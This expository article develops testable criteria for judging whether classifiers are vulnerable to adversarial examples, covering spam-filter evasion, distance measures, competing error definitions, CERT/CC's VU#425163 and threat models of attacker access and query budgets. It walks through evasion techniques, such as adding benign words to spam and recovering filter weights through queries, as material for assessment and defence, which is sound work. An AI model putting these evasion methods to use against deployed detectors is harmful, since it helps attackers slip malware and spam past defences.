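# Defining testable criteria for classifier vulnerability to adversarial examples

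## What a vulnerability criterion has to settle

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or the name of an animal for a photograph. Most classifiers today are trained on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make the classifier err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls such attacks evasion and counts them as integrity violations, meaning that the attacker makes a system work against its intended purpose. Evasion happens after training. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, called poisoning.

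Two competent people can test the same classifier and disagree about whether it is vulnerable to adversarial examples, because one allowed larger changes to the input, searched for longer, or counted a different kind of mistake. A criterion is a written rule that removes this discretion by fixing in advance which evidence makes a classifier count as vulnerable, robust or undetermined.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

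Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that two common kinds of spam filter amount to a list of word weights and a threshold. A toy version might weight five words: "free" +3, "prize" +4, "lunch" −1, "meeting" −2 and "agenda" −3. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the words that occur in it, counting each word once, and the filter labels the message spam if the score is above 2.5. The decision boundary is the border between inputs that get different labels, which here is the line where the score equals 2.5.

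A message with the words "free prize" scores 7, so the filter blocks it. The spammer can turn it into an adversarial example by adding "agenda" and "meeting", which lowers the score to 2, so the filter lets it through even though it still advertises the prize.

Larger classifiers differ mainly in how they compute the score. With more than two labels, a model typically computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score, so the boundary lies where the top two scores are equal. For an image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels.

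### From spam filters to neural networks

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, carried out the word-adding attack on a realistic filter. Their test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The filter missed 94 spam messages when none were altered. When a simulated spammer who knew the filter's weights could add up to 20 words per message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408. A second filter, designed to account for the added words, missed only 93. But the simulated spammer was still targeting the first filter, so this result doesn't guarantee that the second would do as well against a spammer who targeted it.

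Lowd and Meek varied what the spammer knows. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam. Adding words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked much better. With the right source of word counts, fewer than 150 of these words would get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. A spammer who could also send test messages and see how the filter classified them needed only 30 words.

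In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), which replaced word lists with a general search method. Their attack follows the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, to lower the score step by step. They tested it on detectors that recognise malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. Deleting keywords tends to break a PDF file, while adding them is easy, so they allowed only additions. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector, which sums weighted counts much as the toy filter does.

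Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong label. In one set of photographs, the changes made the network label every image "ostrich". They succeeded on every network and image they tried, with changes that people can hardly see.

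That paper drew so much attention that many later authors dated the subject from it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this a misconception and put the start at 2004, with the spam filters. The earlier date matters because it shows that the problem is not limited to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes the same point about linear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues' results also support it, since three of the six models they tested on handwritten digits were linear, and the attack reduced all three to 0% accuracy.

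### How large is a change?

"The smallest change" is undefined until we choose how to measure changes. Three measures dominate the literature, and *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) defines all three. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, and an attacker changes their brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The pixels have changed by 0.3, 0 and −0.4.

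- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed at all: 2.

Brightening all three pixels of the original by 0.1 would give 0.1, about 0.17 and 3. This second change is much smaller by the first two measures but larger by the third.

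Epsilon is the usual name for the largest permitted change. An original input's perturbation set contains all the inputs that an attacker may substitute for it. An epsilon of 0.45 permits the change to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) under L-infinity but not under L2, so a report that gives epsilon without the distance measure does not fully specify the perturbation set.

Researchers disagree about whether the change has to be small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small perturbation. Serban and colleagues object that this requirement confuses the security question. A person might notice a large change, but in most deployments nobody inspects the inputs, and the machine cannot distinguish a large change from a small one. The early spam work did not require subtle changes either,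 as long as the message still sold the product. Both positions are workable, but a criterion has to adopt one explicitly.

### Two senses of "vulnerable"

In research papers, "vulnerable" usually means that someone can induce errors in the model. Security practitioners use the word more narrowly. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles reports of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability in its guide to disclosure as conditions or behaviour that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is the set of things a product must not allow, whether or not they are written down. An induced error is therefore a vulnerability under this definition only if it lets someone do what the policy forbids.

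A test of the model alone can establish that a classifier is vulnerable in the research sense but leave the security sense open, because that also depends on how the classifier is used. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out that buildings had no aircraft-related vulnerabilities before there were aircraft. They argue that stickers on stop signs likewise became a vulnerability of machine-learning systems only when self-driving cars arrived. Serban and colleagues give a contrasting example about safety, in which a lending model can be sensitive to adversarial examples and still be safe to operate if a bank employee double-checks every decision. Spring and colleagues add that a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, access, effort and permitted changes, is only part of a security policy and "falls far short"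 of a whole one.

CERT/CC itself has conflated the two senses. In March 2020 it published a vulnerability note on all neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The note lists no vendor because it concerns no particular product, and its severity fields are blank. Its formal statement is that an attacker can find an input that is within "some arbitrary" epsilon of the original but receives an arbitrarily different label.

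That statement is hard to test as it stands. If it must hold for every epsilon, however small, it is false for ordinary networks, because their scores vary continuously and an input whose top score has a clear lead keeps its label under a small enough change. If it only has to hold for some epsilon, however large, it is true of every classifier that ever outputs more than one label, because the attacker can substitute a different picture. The interesting claims lie between these readings, and testing them requires specifying epsilon and the inputs.

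### What makes a criterion testable

A vulnerability test has to specify exactly what is being tested. CERT/CC separates a product, such as Windows 10, from an instance of it, such as one server running Windows 10, because a flaw in the product may depend on a configuration that a given server lacks. For a classifier, the specification includes the trained weights, any preprocessing of the input, and the threshold, because two assessors who used different thresholds would be testing different classifiers. Biggio and colleagues note that an operator can defeat an attack that only just crosses the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly. In the toy filter, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 blocks the four-word message again.

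The criterion must also specify beforehand what evidence would show that a classifier is vulnerable or that it is not. The evidence for vulnerability is a witness, a recorded input that meets the criterion's definition of an adversarial example. Anyone with the same classifier can rerun the witness and see the error. Showing that the classifier is not vulnerable requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every input in the perturbation set, including those nobody tried.

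The toy filter shows how the two kinds of evidence lead to three outcomes. If the attacker can add at most one of the three negative words to "free prize", which scores 7, the lowest score they can reach is 4, by adding "agenda". Checking all three words proves that the filter is robust within that limit. If the attacker can add two words, "agenda" and "meeting" lower the score to 2, so the filter is vulnerable. But an assessor who tries only "lunch" with "meeting", sees a score of 4, and stops has neither found a witness nor covered the other pairs. That assessor should report "undetermined", even though the filter is vulnerable.

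Checking every permitted input is easy with three words but infeasible with images. The digit images that Szegedy and colleagues used have 784 pixels. If an attacker may leave each pixel alone or move it one step up or down, a single image has 3^784 permitted versions, roughly 10^374. Any search that works by trying inputs will cover only a tiny fraction of them, so failing to find an adversarial example proves little.

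A failed search can make a vulnerable classifier look robust, as Szegedy and colleagues' figures show. For one small network, their directed search brought accuracy on the training images to 0% with an average change of 0.058 per pixel (the root mean square, which for these images is the L2 distance divided by 28). A test using only random noise would have largely missed this weakness. Noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice the size of the directed change, produced an error rate of 0% in the same network, and noise of 0.3 raised it to 5%.

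A directed search can also miss adversarial examples. When Biggio and colleagues turned their gradient attack on neural-network PDF detectors, the networks at first looked much more robust than the linear ones. The search had stalled because the networks' scores are almost flat far from the boundary, which left it with no gradient to follow. The team then added a term that pulled each malicious file towards the features of legitimate files, and many more files evaded the same networks. A rule with two outcomes would have recorded the first result as robustness, and it would also have rewarded whoever ran the weakest attack.

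Finally, two assessors who apply the criterion to the same evidence should reach the same outcome. Words such as "imperceptible" or "reasonable effort" make this less likely unless a number or a procedure defines them. In CERT/CC's 2020 note, "sufficient effort" ranges from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. An assessor who stops after an hour and one who continues for a month could both claim to have met that standard.

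### The choices a criterion has to make

Each of these questions needs a written answer before testing starts, because an assessor who answers afterwards can pick the answer that suits the result.

1. What counts as an error? The filter's label may differ from the truth, or merely from the label it gave before the change.
2. Who is the attacker? The criterion states what the attacker wants and how much effort is available. It also states the access: full access, where the attacker can inspect the model's internals, or query access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs.
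3. Which changes may the attacker make? A distance and an epsilon are one way to answer. "Up to 20 added words" is another.
4. Which attacks must the assessor run, and what must the record of a witness contain?
5. What sort of proof is good enough for a verdict of robust?
6. How does the criterion treat chance, given that some classifiers answer at random and most tests use a sample of inputs?
7. How do results on many separate inputs add up to one verdict? Nearly every classifier makes some mistakes, so a single witness may or may not be enough to condemn the whole model.
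8. If the verdict concerns a product, which security policy would the errors violate, and how should a public catalogue of vulnerabilities record the case?

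## Stating what counts as an adversarial error

To decide whether a changed input has fooled a classifier, an assessor compares the label it receives with some other label. Researchers have used three different labels for this comparison, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature accordingly. Write x for the original input and x′ for the changed one, h for the classifier's label and c for the true label. An x′ from the perturbation set is an adversarial example under

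- prediction change if h(x′) ≠ h(x): its label differs from the one the classifier gave the original;
- corrupted instance if h(x′) ≠ c(x): its label differs from the original's true label;
- error region if h(x′) ≠ c(x′): its label is wrong for the changed input itself.

Under each definition, the classifier is vulnerable at x if the perturbation set contains such an x′, and robust at x otherwise.

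*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within a given distance of x. A classifier that is robust in the constant sense gives the label c(x) throughout the ball, while one that is robust in the exact sense gives each point in the ball its own true label. Many papers do not state their definition, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, so a reader may have to work it out from the formulas.

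### The same input with opposite verdicts

Suppose inputs are single numbers whose true label is negative below 0 and positive otherwise. The original input is −0.1 and epsilon is 0.15, so the attacker can substitute any number from −0.25 to 0.05.

Suppose a perfect classifier switches from negative to positive at 0, where the true label also switches. An attacker changes a negative instance to 0.05, and the classifier's label becomes positive. This is an adversarial example under prediction change because the classifier's label changed, and under corrupted instance because the new label differs from the original's true label. It is not one under error region, because 0.05 really is positive and the classifier labels it correctly. A perfect classifier is always robust under error region because it never makes a mistake.

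A classifier that switches at 0.1 instead labels every number from −0.25 to 0.05 negative, so it is robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. It is vulnerable under the error-region definition, because the attacker can submit 0.05, which is truly positive but is labeled negative by the classifier.

Prediction change and corrupted instance have given the same results so far because both classifiers labelled the original correctly. They differ when the classifier mislabels the original. With the threshold still at 0.1, an original of 0.05 and an epsilon of 0.04, the attacker can reach any number from 0.01 to 0.09. These numbers are all truly positive, but the classifier labels them all negative. The label never changes, so the classifier is robust under prediction change even though every label is wrong.

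| Classifier's threshold | Original | Epsilon | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | −0.1 | 0.15 | vulnerable | vulnerable | robust |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.15 | robust | robust | vulnerable |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | robust | vulnerable | vulnerable |

Prediction change can also count correctly classified inputs as adversarial examples. If epsilon in the last case rises to 0.15, the attacker can reach 0.12, which the classifier correctly labels positive. The perturbation has corrected a mistake, but 0.12 still counts as an adversarial example because the prediction changed.

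### When the definitions agree

Prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test if the classifier labels the original correctly, because h(x) = c(x). Corrupted instance and error region are the same test if no permitted change alters the true label, because c(x′) = c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this second condition truth proximity. The spam filter attack meets both conditions because the filter blocked the original message, and adding "agenda" and "meeting" to an advertisement leaves it an advertisement. All three definitions therefore count the altered message as an adversarial example.

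An exact relation also holds without either condition. If the perturbation set includes x itself, a classifier is robust at x under corrupted instance exactly when it labels x correctly and is robust at x under prediction change. Certificates usually cover only prediction change, but checking that the classifier labels x correctly extends them to corrupted instance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate for prediction change proves a prediction stable but not correct, so a confidently wrong classifier can receive one.

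Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the three definitions nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. Both conditions matter, and an example built on Diochnos and colleagues' formulas shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Diochnos and colleagues studied classifiers that label a binary string positive when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires 7 bits to be 1, while the classifier requires those 7 and 13 more. If all strings are equally likely, the classifier is right on more than 99% of them, because very few strings satisfy even the true rule.

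If the attacker can flip up to 8 bits, the classifier is vulnerable on about 25% of strings under both prediction change and corrupted instance, and on 100% under error region. To turn the classifier's answer from negative to positive, the attacker has to set all 20 bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips on a typical string. Causing a mistake is much easier. The attacker sets the 7 bits of the true rule to 1, which makes the string truly positive, and the classifier almost always still answers negative. In the rare case where the other 13 bits are also all 1, the attacker flips one of them to make the classifier answer negative. An assessor who used prediction change would report that the classifier withstands this attacker on about three quarters of its inputs, even though the attacker can produce a wrong answer from every one of them.

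### Choosing a definition

Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both prefer the error-region definition, mainly because the other definitions can count a perfect classifier as vulnerable. Gourdeau et al. give an extreme case in which the true label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so if an attacker can flip a single bit, a perfect classifier is vulnerable at every input under the corrupted-instance definition. They add that when inputs come from a bounded space and epsilon is large enough, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet the corrupted-instance requirement everywhere.

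Some apparent disagreements about the facts also come from the choice of definition. Several papers had concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict, so that no classifier can have both. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) traces this conclusion to the definition of an adversarial error. If two inputs are closer together than epsilon but have different true labels, a classifier that labels both correctly must change its prediction between them, and the prediction-change definition counts this correct behavior as a vulnerability. Suggala and colleagues count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives both inputs the same label. They prove that the conflict then disappears, provided the reference labels come from the most accurate rule possible. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical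 and quantum learning algorithms*, argues more generally that confusing the definitions leads papers to results that only appear to contradict each other.

Error region is hard to test because it needs the true label of every input the attacker might submit, and a test set has labels only for the originals. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* describes it as typically not measurable and adopts corrupted instance, which Liu also finds more convenient. Diochnos and colleagues answer that defining an error is separate from estimating it, so the other two definitions can serve as approximations to error region. That is reasonable for theory, but assessors need a criterion they can apply using evidence they can collect.

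The problem is more serious for a verdict of robust than for a verdict of vulnerable. Showing vulnerability takes only one witness, and a person can look at that input and supply its true label. A verdict of robust under error region would need the true label of every input in the perturbation set, which nobody has for images.

Prediction change is the easiest definition to test because it needs no true labels, so an assessor can apply it to unlabelled data from a running product. But a useless classifier can be robust under this definition. A spam filter that passes every email never changes its prediction, so it is robust at any epsilon. Under corrupted instance, the same filter is vulnerable at every spam message.

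For most criteria, the corrupted-instance definition is the best choice. It needs only one true label per test input, which an ordinary test set already contains. Its weakness is that it assumes permitted changes preserve the true label, but the choice of perturbation set can address this. A person can also check whether each witness still has its original true label. If it does, the classifier has made a real mistake, so the witness also meets the error-region definition.

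It is worth restricting the corrupted-instance definition to originals that the classifier labels correctly. Otherwise, an original it already gets wrong counts as vulnerable before anyone attacks it. Suggala and colleagues treat such cases as ordinary errors, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also requires a correctly labelled original. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure by calculating accuracy under attack as ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate, which they measure only on originals that the classifier labelled correctly. A classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy that loses half of its correct answers to the attack ends at 45%, as does one with 60% ordinary accuracy that loses a quarter of them. The second classifier is less accurate without an attack but harder to attack, and reporting only the 45% hides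 this difference.

### Targeted, top-k and confidence-based errors

So far an error has meant any label other than the right one, but some uses call for a stricter or looser definition. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) presents a software package for running attacks that lets the user choose among five definitions. (Its term for each is "criterion", but it covers only the definition of the error.) Suppose a classifier correctly labelled a photograph "cat", and after an attacker's change it assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "dog", 0.40 to "cat" and 0.15 to "fox".

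| Foolbox's option | What makes the input adversarial | The changed photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | The predicted label is not the original one | Adversarial |
| Top-k misclassification | The original label is not among the k most probable | Not adversarial for k = 2 |
| Original-class probability | The original label's probability is below a threshold | Adversarial for a threshold of 0.5 |
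| Targeted misclassification | The predicted label is one chosen in advance | Adversarial for "dog", not for "fox" |
| Target-class probability | The chosen label's probability is above a threshold | Not adversarial for "dog" and a threshold of 0.9 |

Top-k errors suit a product that shows its user several suggestions, where the right answer in second place may do no harm. The misclassification option tests for prediction change if the person running the attack supplies the classifier's own label with the input, and for a corrupted instance if they supply the true label.

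An input can meet a probability threshold and get the wrong label, or miss the threshold and get the right one. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) examine the requirement that the true label's probability stay above a threshold throughout the perturbation set. Meeting a threshold above 0.5 guarantees the right label, since no other label can have a higher probability. A threshold of 0.5 or below doesn't guarantee this. The changed photograph, with "cat" at 0.40, passes a threshold of 0.35, but the classifier still calls it a dog. A threshold above 0.5 can instead fail a correctly labelled input, such as a cat photograph with probabilities of 0.40 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.25 for "fox". A criterion about wrong labels should therefore test the label itself, and use a probability only where the product acts on it, for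 example by sending uncertain cases to a person.

Casadio and colleagues also measured how much the definition matters for a single network. They trained a small network on 28-by-28-pixel images and checked it under several definitions using a verifier, a program that searches for proofs of robustness. The network kept the correct label throughout the perturbation set for 34% of test images, and its scores stayed within a fixed distance of their original values for 100% of test images. It met a stricter requirement, that the change in the scores stay in proportion to the change in the input, for 0%. A report could give any of these three figures as the network's "robustness".

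In a targeted error, the classifier gives a label the attacker chose beforehand, like "ostrich" in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment. Every targeted error is also an untargeted error, but not vice versa, so a classifier can be vulnerable to untargeted attacks yet robust to attacks aimed at a particular label. The two kinds of error are the same when there are only two labels.

A criterion for targeted errors has to specify which targets count. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define the risk for a single pair of labels as the share of inputs from one class that an attacker can get classified as a given other class. They average this risk over all original classes for one target, or over all pairs. The averages can hide the risk for an important pair, such as malicious files labelled harmless. In their experiments, they also excluded inputs that belonged to the target class or already received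 its label, since those would not count as successful attacks.

They ran targeted attacks on the most robust of their networks for three image collections, at four resolutions. Forcing a chosen label took larger changes than forcing any error, and some targets took much larger changes than others. But the extra change needed shrank as resolution increased, and they found no pair of labels for which a targeted attack was impractical. For high-resolution images, networks may therefore be little more robust to targeted errors than to errors in general. They used only one attack method and the L2 distance, so an assessor should still test the targets that matter.

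### The wording of VU#425163

The definition in CERT/CC's 2020 note on neural networks, VU#425163, leaves such choices open. Its formal statement concerns a network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which works through the training data in small random batches. The network gives x the label y, but gives "an arbitrarily different label" to some x′ within "some arbitrary" epsilon of x.

The CERT/CC statement compares the network's label for the changed input with its label for the original, so it uses the "prediction change" definition. Since CERT/CC introduces y as the class label in the training data, the statement seems to assume that the network classified the original correctly, in which case the "corrupted instance" definition gives the same result. The statement does not name a distance or say which originals it covers, so each of the two readings of "some arbitrary" (every epsilon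 or at least one) can be divided further. For inputs that can vary continuously, these readings have the following results.

| Which epsilon? | Which originals? | Is the statement true? |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | Every one | False of any continuous network with an input off the decision boundary |
| Every one | At least one | True of every classifier that uses two labels |
| At least one | Every one | True of every classifier that uses two labels |

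The reading with every epsilon and every original fails because a small enough change to the input cannot overturn a clear lead in the scores. Brau and colleagues explain how to calculate a small enough change. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. Under the L2 distance, the label cannot change within a radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by L√2. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 2.0 for "cat" and at most 0.6 for any other label. The gap is at least 1.4, so if L is 1, the radius is at least about 0.99, and the statement is false for this image at any smaller epsilon. In a real network L may be enormous and the radius tiny, but even a tiny radius refutes a claim about every epsilon.

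Now suppose the original can be any input, chosen after epsilon. If we draw a straight line between two inputs with different labels and mark points along it less than epsilon apart, at least two neighbouring points must have different labels. One can serve as x and the other as x′. This argument does not depend on neural networks or their training, and it applies even to a perfect classifier. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, similarly remarks that a network that uses more than one label is almost never robust at every possible input. His exceptions are artificial functions in which two labels tie across a whole strip between their regions. A criterion therefore has to name the data from which the originals come.

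The remaining reading is true because a large enough epsilon lets any image be changed into any other. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity epsilon of 1.1 is large enough, since no two images are more than 1 apart.

Pixel values in digital images usually come in steps of 1/255, so a change smaller than one step is impossible. A claim that adversarial examples exist for every epsilon, however small, is then trivially false, whichever original images it covers.

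The phrase "an arbitrarily different label" is also ambiguous. It could mean any label other than y, or whichever label the attacker wants. Elsewhere in the note, CERT/CC writes that an attacker can, with enough effort, obtain a result of their choosing, which suggests targeted errors.

### A version that can be tested

Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, removes part of the ambiguity by including the parameters in the term itself. An input x with label ℓ has an "(ε, d)-adversarial example" if another input is less than ε away from x under the distance d and gets a label other than ℓ. For a targeted error, Bell adds the target label as a third parameter. The term specifies ε and the distance but not the data or the success rate.

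For the rest, an assessor can borrow from common practice. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the corrupted-instance definition on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The attacker can therefore move each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. With these values, CERT/CC's statement could become:

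> The network h, with its stated weights, preprocessing and tie-breaking rule, is vulnerable if at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images x that it labels correctly have a valid image x′ within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 for which h(x′) ≠ c(x).

The figure of one half is a placeholder, since how often errors must occur depends on what the classifier is for. Evidence can now show the statement to be true or false. Suppose the network correctly labels 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Witnesses for 4,500 of these 9,000 images prove the statement true, and certificates for more than 4,500 prove it false. If an assessor has 3,000 witnesses and 2,000 certificates, the statement is undetermined because the result depends on the other 4,000 images.

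Under the targeted reading, the last condition requires that, for each of the nine wrong labels t, there is a valid x′ within the same distance such that h(x′) = t. This is much harder to establish, because each image needs nine such inputs. It is also easier to refute, because an image fails if just one wrong label is proved unattainable within that distance. A network could easily be vulnerable under the untargeted reading and robust under the targeted one.

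The rewritten statement covers one network, while CERT/CC's covers every network trained by stochastic gradient descent. An assessor could extend the new version to all such networks trained on CIFAR-10, but one counterexample would refute it. That counterexample could be a network of the kind Brau and colleagues describe, whose designers fix the Lipschitz constant in advance and train for wide gaps between scores, if gradient descent produced one with certificates for more than half of its correctly labelled images at the chosen epsilon.

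## Specifying the attacker's goal, access and effort

The rewritten CIFAR-10 statement doesn't mention an attacker. It is true if enough misclassified images exist within 8/255 of the originals, even if only a research team with a copy of the network could find them. A product's operator may care more about whether a particular kind of person could find one. Answering that requires a threat model, which specifies what that person can see and how long they will keep trying.

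*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Suppose a company announces that its spam filter withstands adversarial examples. If a researcher produces one that fools the filter, the company can reply that no real spammer would know the filter's weights, and it can dismiss every later example in a similar way. If the claim instead covers every conceivable attacker, it is false of any filter, because an attacker could break into the server and alter the weights.

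A written threat model also limits what an assessor can count as refuting a claim. If a developer claims robustness to changes with an L2 size of up to 1.5, a witness with a larger L2 change does not refute the claim, even if the change is small by another measure. Carlini and colleagues still consider such a witness worth publishing, because it may show that the claim has little practical value.

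### The attacker's goal

NIST sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to disrupt a service, make it err or extract private information. Adversarial examples make it err, but a criterion also has to specify which errors help the attacker. A malware writer gains when a detector labels a malicious file harmless and usually gains nothing from the opposite error, so the test set for such a detector should contain only malicious files.

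Attackers also care about the whole product's behavior, which can be harder to change than a single classifier output. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore fool the classifier at every moment when it could detect the sign, while one who wants to make the system register a sign that isn't there needs to fool it only once.

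Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. Stickers with a 90% chance of working at each moment hide the sign on only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of drives. A fake sign with a 10% chance of working at each moment succeeds on 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of drives. When Wang and colleagues rescored published attacks to account for the memory, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. So an assessor who counts single wrong labels can reach a different verdict from one who counts cars that miss the sign.

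### Four levels of access

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four levels of access. The toy spam filter illustrates what an attacker can learn at each level. Suppose the attacker wants to get "free prize" past the filter by adding two of the words "lunch", "meeting" and "agenda".

- With full access, the attacker reads the three weights (−1, −2 and −3) and adds the two words with the lowest. Against a neural network, the attacker would compute the gradient.
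- With query access to scores, the attacker submits the original, which scores 7, and then the original plus each word, which scores 6, 5 or 4. Subtraction gives the weights. Attacks on neural networks can estimate the gradient in much the same way, from how the score responds to small changes.
- With query access to labels only, all four of those messages come back as "spam", so they reveal little. The attacker can instead add all three words, which brings the score down to 1 and gets the message through, and then look for a word to remove without the filter blocking it again. Label-only attacks on images also tend to start with a large change that works and then shrink it.
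- In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute with full access, and hopes that the result also fools the target.

An attacker with full access can run a private copy of the model and so imitate any of the three weaker attackers. Robustness against full access therefore implies robustness against the weaker attackers, but not the reverse, provided the permitted changes are the same. If a report shows a weaker attacker succeeding more often than a stronger one, something has probably gone wrong in the testing, such as a search that got stuck. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this pattern "hardness inversion".

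Whether a classifier meets a criterion for vulnerability can depend on the attacker's access. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika, a Google classifier that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to help route attachments to specialised malware scanners, so a wrong label could send a malicious PDF to a scanner built for another file type. With full access to Magika, the team fooled it about 90% of the time by changing 10 bytes. When they worked out the changes on a single substitute model, trained the same way except for randomness, changing 10 bytes fooled Magika 35% of the time. If the criterion requires errors on at least half of the files, the full-access result shows that Magika is vulnerable, but the single-substitute result does not settle the question. Working out the changes on several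 substitutes at once brought the success rate close to that of full access.

An assessor should check which level of access attackers have. Google had published Magika with the weights Gmail was using, so anyone could get full access. Spring and colleagues note that in special cases, an attacker with only query access can reconstruct a model almost exactly by sending it carefully chosen inputs.

### Counting queries

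*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared label-only attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of 200 photographs on which each attack succeeded, for different limits on queries per photograph.

| Attack | 20 queries | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
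|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.5 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| RayS | 2.0 | 16.5 | 25.0 | 51.0 | 89.5 | 100 |
| ADBA | 3.5 | 22.5 | 49.5 | 71.0 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Liu and colleagues' attack | 37.0 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 95.5 | 100 |

If the criterion again requires errors on at least half of the inputs, none of these attacks shows the network to be vulnerable within 20 queries, but the newest does within 50. ADBA is one photograph short of half at 100 queries, and HopSkipJump is still far below half at 5,000.

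A query limit doesn't make a failed search more conclusive. In the column for 50 queries, the best older attack succeeded on 22.5% of the photographs, and then a better method more than doubled that figure without using more queries. A certificate holds against attackers with any access and any number of queries.

A query limit means little unless it includes the queries used to develop the attack on this particular classifier. Otherwise, if a misclassified x′ exists, a program that simply outputs it succeeds with no queries. The newest attack in the table uses a setting that Liu and colleagues selected because it had the highest average success across the query limits. Another version chooses the setting separately for each photograph, which takes about 15 queries. With a limit of five queries, the version with the preselected setting succeeded on 20.5% of the photographs and the other on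 none.

To set the query limit, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes starting from the number of queries a legitimate customer would need, since an attacker using the same service has no reason to accept fewer. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), which is about copying a model by querying it, separates the number of queries an attack needs from the number an attacker can make, which depends on the product and the attacker's determination. An attacker can make more queries by paying for a higher tier of service or using several accounts, as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* points out. The threat model in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also includes attackers who use several accounts to avoid detection. A limit per account can therefore understate how many queries one attacker can make.

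Limiting an attacker to a small number of queries no longer offers much protection. NIST wrote in 2025 that recent label-only and score-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues needed only about 10 to 20 queries to attack image-labelling services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, whereas the ADBA attack had needed tens or hundreds.

### Time, labour and knowledge of the defence

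Queries are only part of the effort an attack takes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Of these two attacks, a limit of 500 queries would admit only the winners', and a tight enough deadline would admit only the third-placed team's. Both teams also relied on their expertise in phishing, which neither query counts nor computing time would measure.

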